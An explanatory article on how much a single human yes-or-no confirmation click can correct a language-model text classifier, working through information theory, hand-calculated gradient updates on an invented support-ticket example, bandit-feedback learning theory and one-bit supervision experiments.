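# Whether one human click can correct a language model's classification

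## What a confirmation click is and what it could correct

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed list. Companies use classifiers to filter spam, flag abusive posts and send customer requests to the right department. A large language model can also do this if it is given a written list of the labels. Some companies add a human check, in which the model proposes a label and a person approves or rejects it with one click.

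A company might sort its support tickets under ten labels, including "billing", "technical fault" and "delivery". A customer writes, "You charged me twice in March." The classifier proposes "billing". An employee sees the ticket, the proposed label and two buttons, yes and no.

Whether the employee's click can correct the model depends on whether the click is true, how much information it adds about the right label, and where the company's software stores it. Truthfully confirming a label that nobody doubted adds almost no information. Even when an employee catches a serious mistake, the correction won't change the model if the software writes it to a log that no training run uses.

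### How the classifier gets from a ticket to a label

The classifier's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training has set. They hold the learned mapping, which is the rule the model uses to turn any input into a label. This rule also covers tickets that customers have not written yet, so changing it affects far more than changing the label on one ticket.

For each ticket the model computes a score, z, for every label. A function called softmax then turns the ten scores into probabilities that add up to one:

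p(billing) = e^z(billing) ÷ (the sum of e^z over all ten labels)

The label with the highest probability becomes the proposal. A language model that writes free text also gives such probabilities. In *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation*, Tsymbalov (2025) told language models to answer with a single digit that stood for one of the options, and recorded the probability that each digit would be the first token (the unit of text a model produces at each step).

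TDWI's *What Is Ground Truth?* (2026) describes training as a loop in which the model makes a prediction, compares it with the correct answer and adjusts. The comparison is usually a loss, a number that grows as the model gives the right label less probability. With one right label, the common cross-entropy loss is −ln p(right label). If "billing" is right, the loss is 0.05 when the model gave it a probability of 0.95, and 2.30 when the model gave it 0.10. The training software then calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Together, these slopes are the gradient. The software moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process over many examples. Since the same weights handle every ticket, a step for one ticket can also change the probabilities for others.

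### Whether the click is true

The correct answers in this loop are called the ground truth. AKIT's *ground truth*, an entry in an Estonian glossary, reproduces two definitions from ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies. Under one, ground truth is the "set of dataset annotations that are taken to be correct"; the annotations come from information outside the dataset, and people may refine them later. The other includes a note that the labels need not match the real-world values. For the ticket classifier, ground truth means the labels that the company treats as right when it trains or scores the model. If the staff file every refund request under "delivery" by mistake, a classifier that does the same will be scored as correct.

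A grounding signal is evidence about the right label that comes from outside the model. The database stores the same "yes" whether an employee clicks it after finding two charges for March in the customer's account or because the model is usually right, but only the first click provides a grounding signal. The second just sends the model's guess back to it, and people tend to favour suggestions they have already seen.

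A person can respond to a proposed label in three ways. A confirmation is a click that marks the label as right. A rejection marks it as wrong without giving the right one, so for the ticket above it rules out "billing" and leaves nine candidates. For a correction, the employee has to pick the right label from a menu or type it.

Tsymbalov's paper reports how often such clicks were correct in a setting very close to the ticket example. A company runs a classifier over Russian-language messages in its support chat, with about 250 possible intents (customers' reasons for writing). Its regular annotators answer yes or no to the predicted intent. For a benchmark of 18,000 such judgements, the company also paid highly qualified experts to answer. The regular annotators matched the experts 80% of the time. Judged by the experts' answers, 87% of the regular annotators' yes clicks and 72% of their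 no clicks were correct.

The experts' answers are only "taken to be correct". Tsymbalov collected one set of them, so the figures don't measure how often two experts would have disagreed. The company routinely shows the same message to several annotators and accepts an answer only when they agree, so it does not treat one click as the truth.

### How much information the click carries

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Naming one of ten equally likely labels carries

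log2(10) = 3.32 bits,

because 2 to the power of 3.32 is 10. Put differently, three well-chosen yes-or-no questions can separate only eight labels, and four can separate sixteen.

A click on yes or no can carry at most one bit, and it reaches that ceiling only when the two answers are equally likely. If p is the probability of a yes, the average information in the answer is

H = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p).

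At p = 0.5 this comes to exactly 1. Now suppose that the classifier is good and the reviewer says yes 95% of the time:

H = 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.29 bits.

Most of the information a confirmation click provides on average comes from the rare no. A no carries 4.32 bits because it is unexpected, while an expected yes carries 0.07. But a no only rules out the proposed label. If the nine remaining labels are equally likely, identifying the correct one takes another log2(9) = 3.17 bits.

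A poor classifier does not make the click more informative either. If the ten labels are equally likely and the model guesses blindly, it is right one time in ten, and the formula gives 0.47 bits. To get a full bit, the software would have to ask whether the ticket belongs to any of five labels, which would be much more tiresome for the employee to answer.

In *One-bit Supervision for Image Classification*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers partly on yes-or-no answers to the model's own guesses, because such answers are quick to give. Their three labellers took 2.72 seconds on average to judge whether a proposed label fitted an image, with a precision of 92.3%, whereas choosing a full label from a list of 1,000 classes takes around a minute. The full label carries almost 10 bits, and they acknowledge that asking about a single class yields less than the one bit in their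 title. A click therefore takes about a twentieth of the time and provides at most a tenth of the information.

That comparison somewhat overstates the click's advantage. Hu and colleagues used 50 correct and 50 incorrect proposals in their timing test. A yes or no gives the most information at that mix, which a classifier with few errors won't produce. Full labels are also unusually slow when the list of classes is long. In Tsymbalov's support chat, a yes or no took 6.8 seconds and a choice among the classifier's five likeliest intents took 13.4. The choice took about twice as long but can give up to log2(5) = 2.32 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for a yes or no, so a short menu removes much of the click's advantage.

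False clicks lower the yield further, and by more than the error rate suggests. In *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022) treat a wrong answer as a flipped bit and multiply the number of usable answers by one minus the error rate, so an error rate of 20% would leave 80% of the value. This overstates the information that remains, because a reviewer who tossed a coin would keep half the value while giving the company no information.

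Tsymbalov's published rates imply that the experts approved about 60% of the classifier's proposals, so a click that always matched theirs would have carried 0.97 bits of information. With the regular annotators' actual errors, the standard formula for a noisy channel gives about 0.28 bits. Their clicks therefore lost roughly 70% of the information, even though they agreed with the experts 80% of the time.

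Even a true correction leaves something out when a ticket has no single right label. "The app crashed while I was paying and now I see two charges" describes both a billing problem and a technical one. Sucholutsky and colleagues compare hard labels, which name one class, with soft labels, which give a probability or a degree of closeness for every class. In their analysis, the two perform similarly when there are many examples per class, but soft labels do much better when there are few. They studied how well a model recovers the similarities between items, mostly with simulations and images, so the result applies only loosely to tickets. Still, it suggests that a bare yes gives particularly little information when there is only one click.

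Software cannot recover information that a person never gave. In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues had 136 people review written descriptions of short videos. Some could only answer yes or no; others marked the wrong words, replaced them, or wrote freely. One description had a person carrying bags of books up the stairs, but the person in the video was carrying paper towels. Answering "no" doesn't show whether the person, the action or the object is wrong, but a correction does.

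The researchers then had a language model, Llama 3, rewrite the descriptions using this feedback, and fine-tuned (further trained) two video models on the rewritten text. When the feedback was word-level corrections, the accuracy of one model, Video-LLaVA, rose to 81.7%, compared with 68.4% when it was trained on the raw corrections. When the feedback was yes-or-no answers, its accuracy fell by 38.9 percentage points, because Llama 3 filled in missing details with plausible inventions. The other model lost only 2.1 points, and the researchers had set aside just ten clips for testing, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The explanation is still sound, because a "no" doesn't supply the correct description.

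### Where the click goes

The least a click can change is the stored record of one ticket. A correction replaces "billing" with another label, a rejection sends the ticket to someone who can find the right one, and a confirmation keeps the label and marks it as checked. At most, this changes how the company handles that ticket and slightly shifts its estimate of the classifier's accuracy. The learned mapping stays the same, so the classifier will compute the same probabilities if the same message arrives tomorrow. Stored records can still change the mapping later, through retraining. The company in Tsymbalov's paper uses its annotators' answers both to check the classifier and to retrain it, and until it retrains the classifier, the answers serve only as checks.

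Software can also write the click into the prompt, the text that a language model receives along with each new ticket, or into a memory from which it assembles later prompts. Shahriari and colleagues did this in their training examples, where they followed the description of a video with a statement that a user had judged it and answered "NO", and then asked whether the description was accurate. The "NO" answers the question for that video but is hardly evidence of anything for a different one. A prompt can at most change the outputs for tickets that arrive while the text is present. The model's weights stay the same, so the earlier behaviour returns once the software drops the text.

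A click changes the learned mapping only if it is used to update the model's weights. A confirmation or correction supplies a target label, and the training software can take a gradient step towards it. A rejection supplies no target, so the software needs another rule, such as lowering the probability of the rejected label. Because the model uses the same weights for every future ticket, an update could fix a whole group of related errors or make it get tickets wrong that it used to get right. The effect of a single click depends on the size of the step and on how closely other tickets resemble this one.

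The last destination is a reward, a number such as 1 for yes and 0 for no that the software attaches to the model's proposal. A reward has no effect until a training run uses it to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. This changes the model's weights, so a reward can affect as wide a range of outputs as a target label can. Some developers first train a separate reward model on many human judgements and use its scores for outputs that no person has reviewed. Unlike a target label, a reward only grades what the model produced. A 0 for "billing" does not directly identify "technical fault" as the correct label; the model has to produce "technical fault" and receive a 1 for it before the reward can favour that label.

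## One click on a ticket classifier, calculated by hand

If a classifier is small enough, we can calculate exactly how one click affects every other ticket. The tickets, probabilities and similarities in this example are invented.

The company uses four labels: billing, refund, technical and other. Its staff file every request for money back under "refund". A customer writes, "You charged me twice in March. Please send one payment back." The classifier gives billing a probability of 0.70, refund 0.20, technical 0.07 and other 0.03, so it proposes "billing", which is wrong.

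### The update formula

A language model first turns each ticket into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings in similar directions. The software scales every embedding to length 1 and never changes it afterwards. On top sits a linear layer, which holds one list of weights for each label. To get the score of label k for ticket x, the layer multiplies the label's weights w_k by the matching numbers in the embedding h(x) and adds up the results:

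z_k(x) = w_k · h(x)

Softmax works as before, and training updates only the linear layer. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) uses the same simplification to study single training steps.

Let t_k be 1 for the target label and 0 for the other three. The cross-entropy loss, −ln p(target), equals −z(target) plus the logarithm of the sum of all the e^z terms. If the score of label k rises slightly, the loss therefore changes at the rate p_k − t_k. Since the score is a product of weights and embedding, the slope for the weights w_k is the same number times h(x). A step against that slope, with learning rate η, gives

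new w_k = old w_k + η × (t_k − p_k) × h(x).

For any other ticket x′, multiplying the new weights by h(x′) shows how far its scores have moved:

change in z_k(x′) = η × (t_k − p_k) × s, where s = h(x) · h(x′).

Because both embeddings have length 1, s is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for two tickets with the same embedding, 0 for embeddings at right angles and −1 for opposite embeddings. So the change in a ticket's score is the learning rate, times the gap between target and prediction on the clicked ticket, times the similarity s of the two tickets.

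### Three clicks on the same ticket

For the clicked ticket, s is 1. A learning rate of 1 makes the effect of a single step easy to see. Each class's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e raised to the change in that class's score, then divided by the sum of these products over all classes.

If the employee confirms "billing", the four scores change by +0.30, −0.20, −0.07 and −0.03. The multiplication gives 0.945, 0.164, 0.065 and 0.029, which add up to 1.203. Billing ends at 0.945 ÷ 1.203 = 0.79. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the click is correct, so this careless yes lowers the right label from 0.20 to 0.14. If the classifier had already given billing 0.95, its score would have risen by only 0.05, so an expected yes hardly changes the weights.

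A correction to "refund" changes the scores by −0.70, +0.80, −0.07 and −0.03. Multiplying each old probability by the exponential of its score change gives 0.348, 0.445, 0.065 and 0.029. Dividing by their total, 0.887, raises refund to 0.50 and lowers billing to 0.39, so the label on this ticket changes after one step.

A rejection has no target, so it needs a different loss. A common choice is −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of the rejected label. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) uses it to make unwanted words less likely. Its slopes lower the score of the rejected label by p and raise the score of every other label k by p × p_k ÷ (1 − p). Here that means −0.70 for billing, +0.47 for refund, +0.16 for technical and +0.07 for other. The products are 0.348, 0.319, 0.082 and 0.032, which add up to 0.781.

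| Label | Before the click | After confirming "billing" | After correcting to "refund" | After rejecting "billing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| billing | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| refund | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| technical | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| other | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Some columns miss 1.00 by a hundredth because of rounding. After the rejection, the classifier still proposes "billing".

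### Who gets the probability that a rejection frees

The rejection step is identical to a correction towards a target computed from the classifier's own probabilities. Removing billing and scaling up the other original probabilities until they add up to one gives a target of 0.67 for refund, 0.23 for technical and 0.10 for other. Subtracting the original probabilities from these gives +0.47, +0.16 and +0.07, which are the changes in the scores above. The employee's click only ruled out billing, so the preference for refund comes from the classifier's original probabilities.

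This happens to help on the double-charge ticket. If the right label were "technical" instead, the same rejection would raise technical from 0.07 to 0.11, but it would also raise refund, a wrong label, from 0.20 to 0.41. A second rejection of "billing" would raise refund to 0.56 and leave technical at 0.11, so the classifier would have replaced one wrong label with another. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) lists this as a flaw of the loss in text generation, where penalising one word unintentionally makes irrelevant words more likely.

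Other penalties change the amounts but not the order. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) penalise the probability of a wrong answer directly, which also raises the other scores in proportion to their current probabilities. On the ticket, their penalty leaves billing at 0.63 and refund at 0.26. Reversing the sign of the cross-entropy loss, the case Ren analyses, gives 0.60 and 0.28. Whether the redistribution helps depends on how good the model's second choice is. For Zhu and colleagues, it was good enough that training on many wrong answers, and no right ones, raised a mathematics model's first-try accuracy on one test from 63.2% to 75.7%.

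Ren also proves that reversing the cross-entropy loss always raises the likeliest of the remaining labels, and finds that it lowers the others most when the penalised label was already unlikely. If the software penalised "other" this way when its probability was 0.03, billing would rise to 0.81 and refund would fall to 0.14. A reviewer only sees the model's top label, so a fresh rejection never has this effect, but a stored rejection could if the software replayed it after the label had become unlikely. The loss −ln(1 − p) avoids most of the damage because its step shrinks along with p.

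Software that has the right label could also combine the correction with a penalty for "billing". That raises the probability of "refund" to 0.72 in one step, largely because the scores move further. But it follows from the gradient in *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) that when the rejected option held more than half of the probability, the scores of irrelevant options rise as well. The score for "technical" would go up by 0.09 even though the employee had just chosen "refund".

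### Other tickets

Another customer writes, "I cancelled in May but paid for June. Can I have that money back?" This ticket also belongs under "refund". Suppose its similarity to the double-charge ticket is 0.5 and the classifier starts from the same four probabilities. The correction on the double-charge ticket then moves the new ticket's scores half as far: −0.35, +0.40, −0.035 and −0.015. The products are 0.493, 0.298, 0.068 and 0.030, which add up to 0.889. Billing falls to 0.56 and refund rises to 0.34, so the classifier still wrongly labels the cancellation ticket "billing".

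Billing starts at a probability of 0.70 and refund at 0.20, so billing's score is ln(0.70 ÷ 0.20) = 1.253 higher. With a learning rate of 1, one correction narrows that gap by 0.80 + 0.70 = 1.50, multiplied by the ticket's similarity to the corrected one. The label therefore changes to refund only on tickets with a similarity above 1.253 ÷ 1.50, or about 0.84.

The software can also repeat the step, using the same correction again. Each repetition does less, because the double-charge ticket is already closer to its target:

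| Corrections applied to the double-charge ticket | Double-charge ticket: billing / refund | Cancellation ticket: billing / refund |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 / 0.20 | 0.70 / 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.39 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.22 / 0.69 | 0.46 / 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.15 / 0.78 | 0.40 / 0.50 |

The third step gives the cancellation ticket the right label. Another customer might ask, "Why did my bill go up in June?", which is a billing question. If that ticket also has a similarity of 0.5 to the double-charge ticket and the same starting probabilities, every number in the last column applies to it too, and the third step changes its label from right to wrong. This happens because the formula has no term for the true label of x′.

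A smaller learning rate or fewer repetitions would protect the billing question only by leaving the cancellation ticket uncorrected. It would help if the classifier started out more confident about the billing question. At 0.90 for billing and 0.06 for refund, the gap between the scores is 2.71, and three steps do not close it. But that confidence comes from what the classifier had already learned. If two tickets start out alike, the software needs a label on at least one of them to separate them.

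### Why one click leaves the mapping open

The employee who changed "billing" to "refund" may have followed the rule that requests for money back are refunds. The same correction also fits a rule that all double charges are refunds, or that all tickets about March are refunds. The clicked ticket is a refund under all three rules, but the cancellation ticket is a refund only under the first, because it asks for money back without mentioning a double charge or March.

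One click also leaves the weights largely undetermined. E5, one of the embedding models tested in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2025), produces embeddings of 1,024 numbers. With embeddings of this size, the linear layer has 1,024 weights for each label. The click gives information about only one combination of these weights, their dot product with the clicked ticket's embedding. Changing the weights along the 1,023 directions at right angles to that embedding leaves every score on the clicked ticket unchanged, but can produce any label on a ticket whose embedding points in even a slightly different direction.

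Gradient descent still arrives at one of these mappings. It moves the weights only along h(x), so it makes the smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, that gives the clicked ticket its new scores. Other tickets' scores then change according to how similar those tickets are to the clicked one. This is a reasonable guess when similar tickets usually share a label, but the click provides no evidence that they do.

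Réveillard and colleagues show how little a system could conclude if it never guessed. In their model, the system receives a stream of questions as embeddings. For each one, it either asks an expert for the true label or answers by itself and gets no feedback. One of their algorithms assumes that each label occupies a convex region, meaning that the region contains the straight path between any two of its points. The algorithm answers by itself only if the new question lies inside the smallest convex region around the questions the expert has already given that label. If the assumption holds, it never makes a mistake. But after one expert answer, the region is a single point, and the system can label only an exact repeat. The number of labelled questions needed to give a region any volume grows at least in proportion to the number of dimensions, and the number needed to cover much of the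 space grows exponentially. With 1,024 dimensions, no company will collect that many, so a practical classifier has to rely on similarity and accept some errors.

### When one click could be enough

One click can identify the correct mapping if only a few candidate mappings remain and they disagree about the clicked ticket. A yes-or-no answer can split the candidates into two groups, and a correction that picks one of four labels can split them into at most four.

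Tight clusters come close to this. If all refund requests had a similarity of at least 0.9 to the double-charge ticket and everything else had a similarity near 0, one correction would fix every refund request that started from the same probabilities and leave the other tickets almost untouched. Réveillard and colleagues prove a related result for an algorithm that asks an expert for labels until it has located each cluster's centre, then always picks the nearest centre. They assume that the squared distance between centres is at least 80 times the number of dimensions times the squared spread of a cluster. At that minimum distance, their stopping rule requires four or five expert labels per cluster for the longest run the theorem covers. If the centres were slightly more than twice as far apart, one label per cluster would be enough. The expert in their model is never wrong, unlike the annotators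 in Tsymbalov's support chat, and gives the right label instead of a yes or no.

Réveillard and colleagues also ran tests on real questions from Quora, sorted into 1,103 groups that could each share one answer. One method learned from expert labels at the start and then always chose the group with the nearest centre. Its total penalty kept growing at a roughly constant rate. The best of their own methods asked the expert whenever the two nearest groups were at similar distances, and its total penalty grew more and more slowly. The groups were evidently not separate enough for the system to stop asking after its first examples.

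A swapped label name is easier to correct. Suppose the classifier separates refunds from billing questions perfectly, but a programmer may have entered the two names in the wrong order. Only two mappings are possible, and one accurate click on a clear refund request identifies the right one, even if the click only marks the label as wrong. If ten names could be in any order, 10! = 3,628,800 mappings would be possible, and identifying the right one could take nine corrections.

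The same goes for a single wrong rule. A classifier's written instructions may include the line "file all double charges under billing". One correction on the double-charge ticket can lead an employee to that line, and changing it fixes every ticket it covers. In both cases, though, a person who knows what else could be wrong makes the repair. A gradient step from the same click would still affect other tickets according to how similar they are to the corrected one.

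### What the linear layer leaves out

In a full language model, training can change the embeddings as well as the final layer, so the similarities between inputs can change too. Ren derives a version of the update formula for this case, which keeps the gap between target and prediction but replaces the cosine with a similarity between gradients. Two inputs count as similar if changing the weights affects their scores in similar ways. This version is an approximation for small steps, whereas the formula for the linear layer gives the exact changes in the scores at any learning rate. Learning rates also aren't comparable between the two cases. Zhu and colleagues trained their models with a rate of 0.000001, but in a full model the similarity term adds up contributions from billions of weights.

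Ren demonstrates the effect with handwritten digits. One training step on a correctly labelled image of a 4 raised the probability of the label "4" for an image of a 9, which looks somewhat similar, and hardly changed the prediction for a 0. The 9 became more likely to get a wrong label, as did the question about the June bill.

A full network may confine an update better than the example suggests. *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a step on one input strongly changed a linear classifier's prediction for a distant input, but changed a nonlinear classifier's relatively little. Part of the linear classifier's problem is that inputs with large numbers react more strongly, which scaling every embedding to length 1 prevents. *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (2021) reports that updates to neural networks affect related inputs more than unrelated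 ones from early in training, well before the networks reach their final accuracy. But a refund request and a billing question about the same month's charge are also related, so correcting one could still change the prediction for the other. Experiments that write one correction into a full model's weights test this directly.

Language models also produce text in tokens, and a label such as "technical fault" may take several. After the first token, the input includes the tokens already written, so the similarities change from one position to the next. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) therefore applies the one-step formula only to the first token of an answer. Tsymbalov's labels are single digits, so the first token decides the label and the formula can be used.

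The hand calculation predicts what one rejection does at the moment of the update, but its effect after thousands of mixed yes and no clicks has to be measured. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested whether the redistribution after a penalty keeps steering a model as training continues. They checked whether penalties at earlier stages of training moved the model towards the answers it gave once fully trained. The penalties consistently did so when training consisted only of penalties. When the researchers combined penalties with rewards in two common reinforcement learning methods, the penalties mostly worked against the rewarded changes and set no stable direction of their own.

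## Training on yes or no answers to the model's own guesses

A single update also affects how the model classifies similar tickets, whether or not they belong under the same label. Many clicks can show where this causes errors, because some of those similar tickets get clicks of their own. Theorists have worked out how many mistakes a learner makes when its only feedback is yes or no, and researchers have trained image classifiers on tens of thousands of such answers.

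### Bandit feedback and regret

Bandit feedback shows only whether the learner's own guess was right. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler facing a row of them sees what the chosen machine pays out but not what the others would have paid. Similarly, when an employee clicks no on "billing", the click shows that one of the other nine labels must be right but not which one. A yes gives the full label, provided that each ticket has only one. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (Erez, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same situation for images, where a classifier picks one of more than 10,000 labels and a human rater judges whether the pick is right.

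Theorists score such a learner by its regret, which is the number of mistakes it makes minus the number that the best fixed rule would have made on the same items. The best rule comes from a set of candidates chosen beforehand, such as all linear layers of a certain size. If the learner gets 500 of 10,000 tickets wrong and the best candidate would have got 300 wrong, the regret is 200. If some candidate makes no mistakes, the regret is the learner's number of mistakes. When regret grows more slowly than the number of tickets, the learner's error rate approaches that of the best rule.

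The theory also assumes that every yes and no is true, which was far from the case in Tsymbalov's support chat.

### How the Banditron learns

*Efficient Bandit Algorithms for Online Multiclass Prediction* (Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari, 2008) adapts an old learning rule, the Perceptron, to yes-or-no feedback and calls the result the Banditron. The Perceptron keeps one list of weights for each label, like the linear layer in the ticket example. It needs full labels because, after a mistake, it adds the item's numbers, x, to the weights of the right label and subtracts them from the weights of the label it guessed. After a correct guess, it changes nothing.

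With only a yes or a no, the Perceptron gets stuck. A yes calls for no change. A no calls for adding x to the right label's weights, but the software doesn't know which label that is. The Banditron gets around this by sometimes showing the reviewer a random label. A setting called γ controls how often. With ten labels and γ = 0.05, one round goes like this:

1. The software computes the scores and notes the top label.
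2. With probability 0.95 it shows the top label, and with probability 0.05 it draws one of the ten labels at random. The top label therefore appears with probability 0.955 and each of the others with probability 0.005.
3. The reviewer clicks yes or no.
4. The software subtracts x from the top label's weights, whatever the answer. If the answer was yes, it also adds x to the weights of the label it showed, divided by the probability with which it showed that label.

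A yes to the top label adds x ÷ 0.955 to the weights and subtracts x, a net increase of only 0.047 times x. A yes to any other label adds x ÷ 0.005, or 200 times x.

The division makes up for how rarely the other labels appear. Suppose the top label is "billing" and the right one is "refund". The software shows "refund" for one in 200 such tickets and then adds 200 times x to its weights, which averages out at one x per ticket, just as in the Perceptron. If "billing" is right, the reviewer confirms it in 95.5% of cases and its weights rise by 0.047 times x. In the other 4.5%, the software shows a random other label, the reviewer rejects it, and the weights of "billing" fall by x. These changes cancel out on average, which matches the Perceptron, since it changes nothing when its top label is right. Kakade and colleagues prove that the average update is always the same as the Perceptron's.

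This average combines clicks that count very unevenly. One lucky click makes the whole correction for 200 tickets, so a careless yes to a random wrong label would do 200 times the usual damage. With the 250 intents in Tsymbalov's support chat, each wrong guess would have only a one-in-5,000 chance of leading to the right label. Employees would also see a label other than the software's best guess on nearly 5% of tickets, which might make them trust the proposals less.

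The guarantees are weaker than with full labels too. If some set of weights separates the labels cleanly, the Perceptron makes a limited number of mistakes however many items arrive, but the Banditron's expected number of mistakes can grow with the square root of the number of items, so four times as many tickets could bring twice as many mistakes. On noisier data, the guaranteed limit on extra mistakes grows with the two-thirds power of the number of items, so eight times as many tickets could bring four times as many extra mistakes. Extra here means beyond the best weights' hinge loss, which is never smaller than the number of mistakes those weights make, so the limit is not quite a regret bound.

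One test in Kakade and colleagues' paper used 673,768 Reuters news articles, each with exactly one of four topic labels. The software was given the words in each article but not their order. Over the whole run, the Banditron's error rate was 16.3% and the Perceptron's was 5.3%. Part of the difference comes from the Banditron's random guesses. With γ at 0.05 and four labels, 3.75% of its guesses were not its top label. The researchers had tried many values of γ and reported the best, which a company starting from nothing couldn't do. However, the Banditron's error rate was falling about as fast as the Perceptron's as the run went on.

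A learner doesn't need random guesses if it has a list of candidate rules. Kakade and colleagues describe a learner that guesses the label given by the largest number of rules and, after a no, removes every rule that gave that label. With ten labels, at least a tenth of the rules give the most popular one, so each no removes at least a tenth of the list. If the list starts with 1,000 rules and one of them is always right, the learner makes at most 69 mistakes (10 × ln(1,000)). A correction that gave the right label would remove at least half of the list, because the right label was no more popular than the wrong guess, and the limit would be nine mistakes. But no computer could list all the rules that a linear layer with 1,024 weights per label can express.

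### What the missing label costs

Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, compare the best possible learner given yes-or-no feedback with the best possible learner given full labels. The comparison sets no limit on computing and uses the worst sequence of items that an opponent could choose. If one of the candidate rules is always right, yes-or-no feedback leads to at most 8 × k × ln(k) times as many mistakes, where k is the number of labels.

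With ten labels that comes to 184, a loose upper bound. The paper's hard case reaches about (k − 1) ÷ 2, or 4.5. There, the candidate rules include every possible way of labelling a finite set of messages, so the label of one message reveals nothing about any other. A learner that receives corrections makes at most one mistake per message. A learner told only yes or no has to try another label each time the message comes back, and it makes at least 4.5 wrong guesses per message on average. In this case a click helps only with the message it was given for, and a single no is usually not enough to identify that message's label.

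If none of the candidate rules is always right, the multiplier applies to the regret and is about the square root of k, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 3.2 for ten labels. This multiplier is smaller, but the regret with full labels is larger in this case and keeps growing as more items arrive.

*Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) removes the logarithm from the result for a perfect rule. Training on yes or no answers instead of full labels then multiplies the limit on mistakes by at most a constant times k, and for some sets of rules no learner can do better. This result requires that each item has one right label and that the learner may guess at random. If the learner doesn't use randomness, an opponent can predict every guess and always make the right label one that the learner has not tried yet, and for some sets of rules the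 extra logarithm remains. If the best rule is imperfect and gets r items wrong, the number of mistakes is at most a constant times k × (m + r), where m is the best limit on mistakes for a non-random learner with full labels. Each item that the best rule gets wrong can therefore add around k mistakes.

With a short list of rules, the price can almost disappear. Erez and colleagues assume a finite number of candidate rules, N, and one right label per item, or at most a few. None of the rules has to be perfect. Up to logarithmic factors, the lowest regret that any learner can guarantee over T items is the smaller of

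N + √T and √(k × T).

With full labels, the regret would be about √T, where T is the number of messages. With bandit feedback, it could be about √(k × T), where k is the number of intents. For 250 intents and 100,000 messages, these figures are 316 and 5,000, so bandit feedback could make the regret about 16 times as large. If the company had only 100 candidate rules to choose from, the regret with bandit feedback would be 416, close to the figure for full labels. With more than about 5,000 rules, it can reach the full 5,000, even if the messages arrive at random instead of being picked by an opponent. The list of candidate rules is short if the fix is to a swapped label name or one wrong line in the instructions, but not if it involves retraining a whole layer of weights.

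Réveillard and colleagues, whose system either asks an expert or guesses without feedback, also give regret bounds for their two methods. The first maps each label's region and works if the number of questions, T, is at least exponential in the number of embedding dimensions, d. Its regret then grows no faster than (log T)^d. The second relies on clusters and can be used with up to e^d questions. If the questions do form clusters, its regret is proportional to N × log(N), where N is now the number of labels. For embeddings of 1,024 numbers, e^d has 445 digits, so every real system will get fewer than e^d questions.

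All these results count the mistakes a classifier makes while it is learning. A company could also collect a large batch of clicks, retrain the classifier and care only about how good it is afterwards. Erez and colleagues leave open how much worse the missing labels make the classifier in that case, but experiments on images give some idea.

### An experiment with 47,000 answers

In 2020, Hu and colleagues tried to train a better image classifier with yes-or-no answers than with full labels on the same budget, measured in bits. CIFAR100, the smallest of their three datasets, has 50,000 small training images in 100 classes, so a full label counts as log2(100) = 6.64 bits and a yes-or-no answer as one. The baseline classifier got 10,000 full labels, or 66,400 bits. The new classifier got 3,000 full labels and 47,000 yes-or-no answers, or 66,900 bits.

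Both used Mean Teacher, a method that learns from unlabelled images as well as labelled ones. It keeps two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. Gradient steps train the student, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Training moves the student's prediction towards the teacher's on every image, and also towards the right label on labelled images.

Trained on only its 3,000 full labels, the classifier was right on 51.5% of the test images. It then guessed the class of 27,000 randomly chosen images and was retrained after software marked each guess yes or no. The retrained classifier guessed the classes of the remaining 20,000 images, and was then trained one last time. The software, rather than a person clicking, checked each guess against the dataset's own labels, so every answer was correct.

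An image with a confirmed guess joined the labelled set. After a rejection, the software lowered the teacher's score for the rejected class so far that the class's probability fell to almost zero. The other classes' probabilities rose in proportion, and the student learned to match them. This is the same redistribution as in the hand calculation for "billing", except that it starts from the teacher's probabilities. Hu and colleagues call it negative label suppression.

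They also ran the experiment without using the rejections:

| | CIFAR100 | Mini-ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Right labels in the baseline | 10,000 | 10,000 | 128,000 |
| Right labels with yes-or-no answers | 28,300 | 15,200 | 505,000 |
| Accuracy of the baseline | 69.76% | 41.06% | 58.16% |
| Accuracy with confirmations only | 69.39% | 39.68% | 55.64% |
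| Accuracy with confirmations and rejections | 73.76% | 45.54% | 60.40% |

The second count of right labels includes the full labels from the start. On CIFAR100, about 25,300 confirmed guesses gave the classifier nearly three times as many right labels as the baseline had, but without the rejections it scored 0.37 points lower than the baseline, a difference that could be chance. On ImageNet, it scored 2.5 points lower despite having four times as many right labels.

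Suppressing the rejected labels added between 4.4 and 5.9 points and put the method 2.2 to 4.5 points ahead of the baseline. A rejection excludes only one class out of 100 or 1,000, but that class is the one the model predicted. According to Hu and colleagues, suppression helps mainly by preventing the student and the teacher from converging on the same wrong answer.

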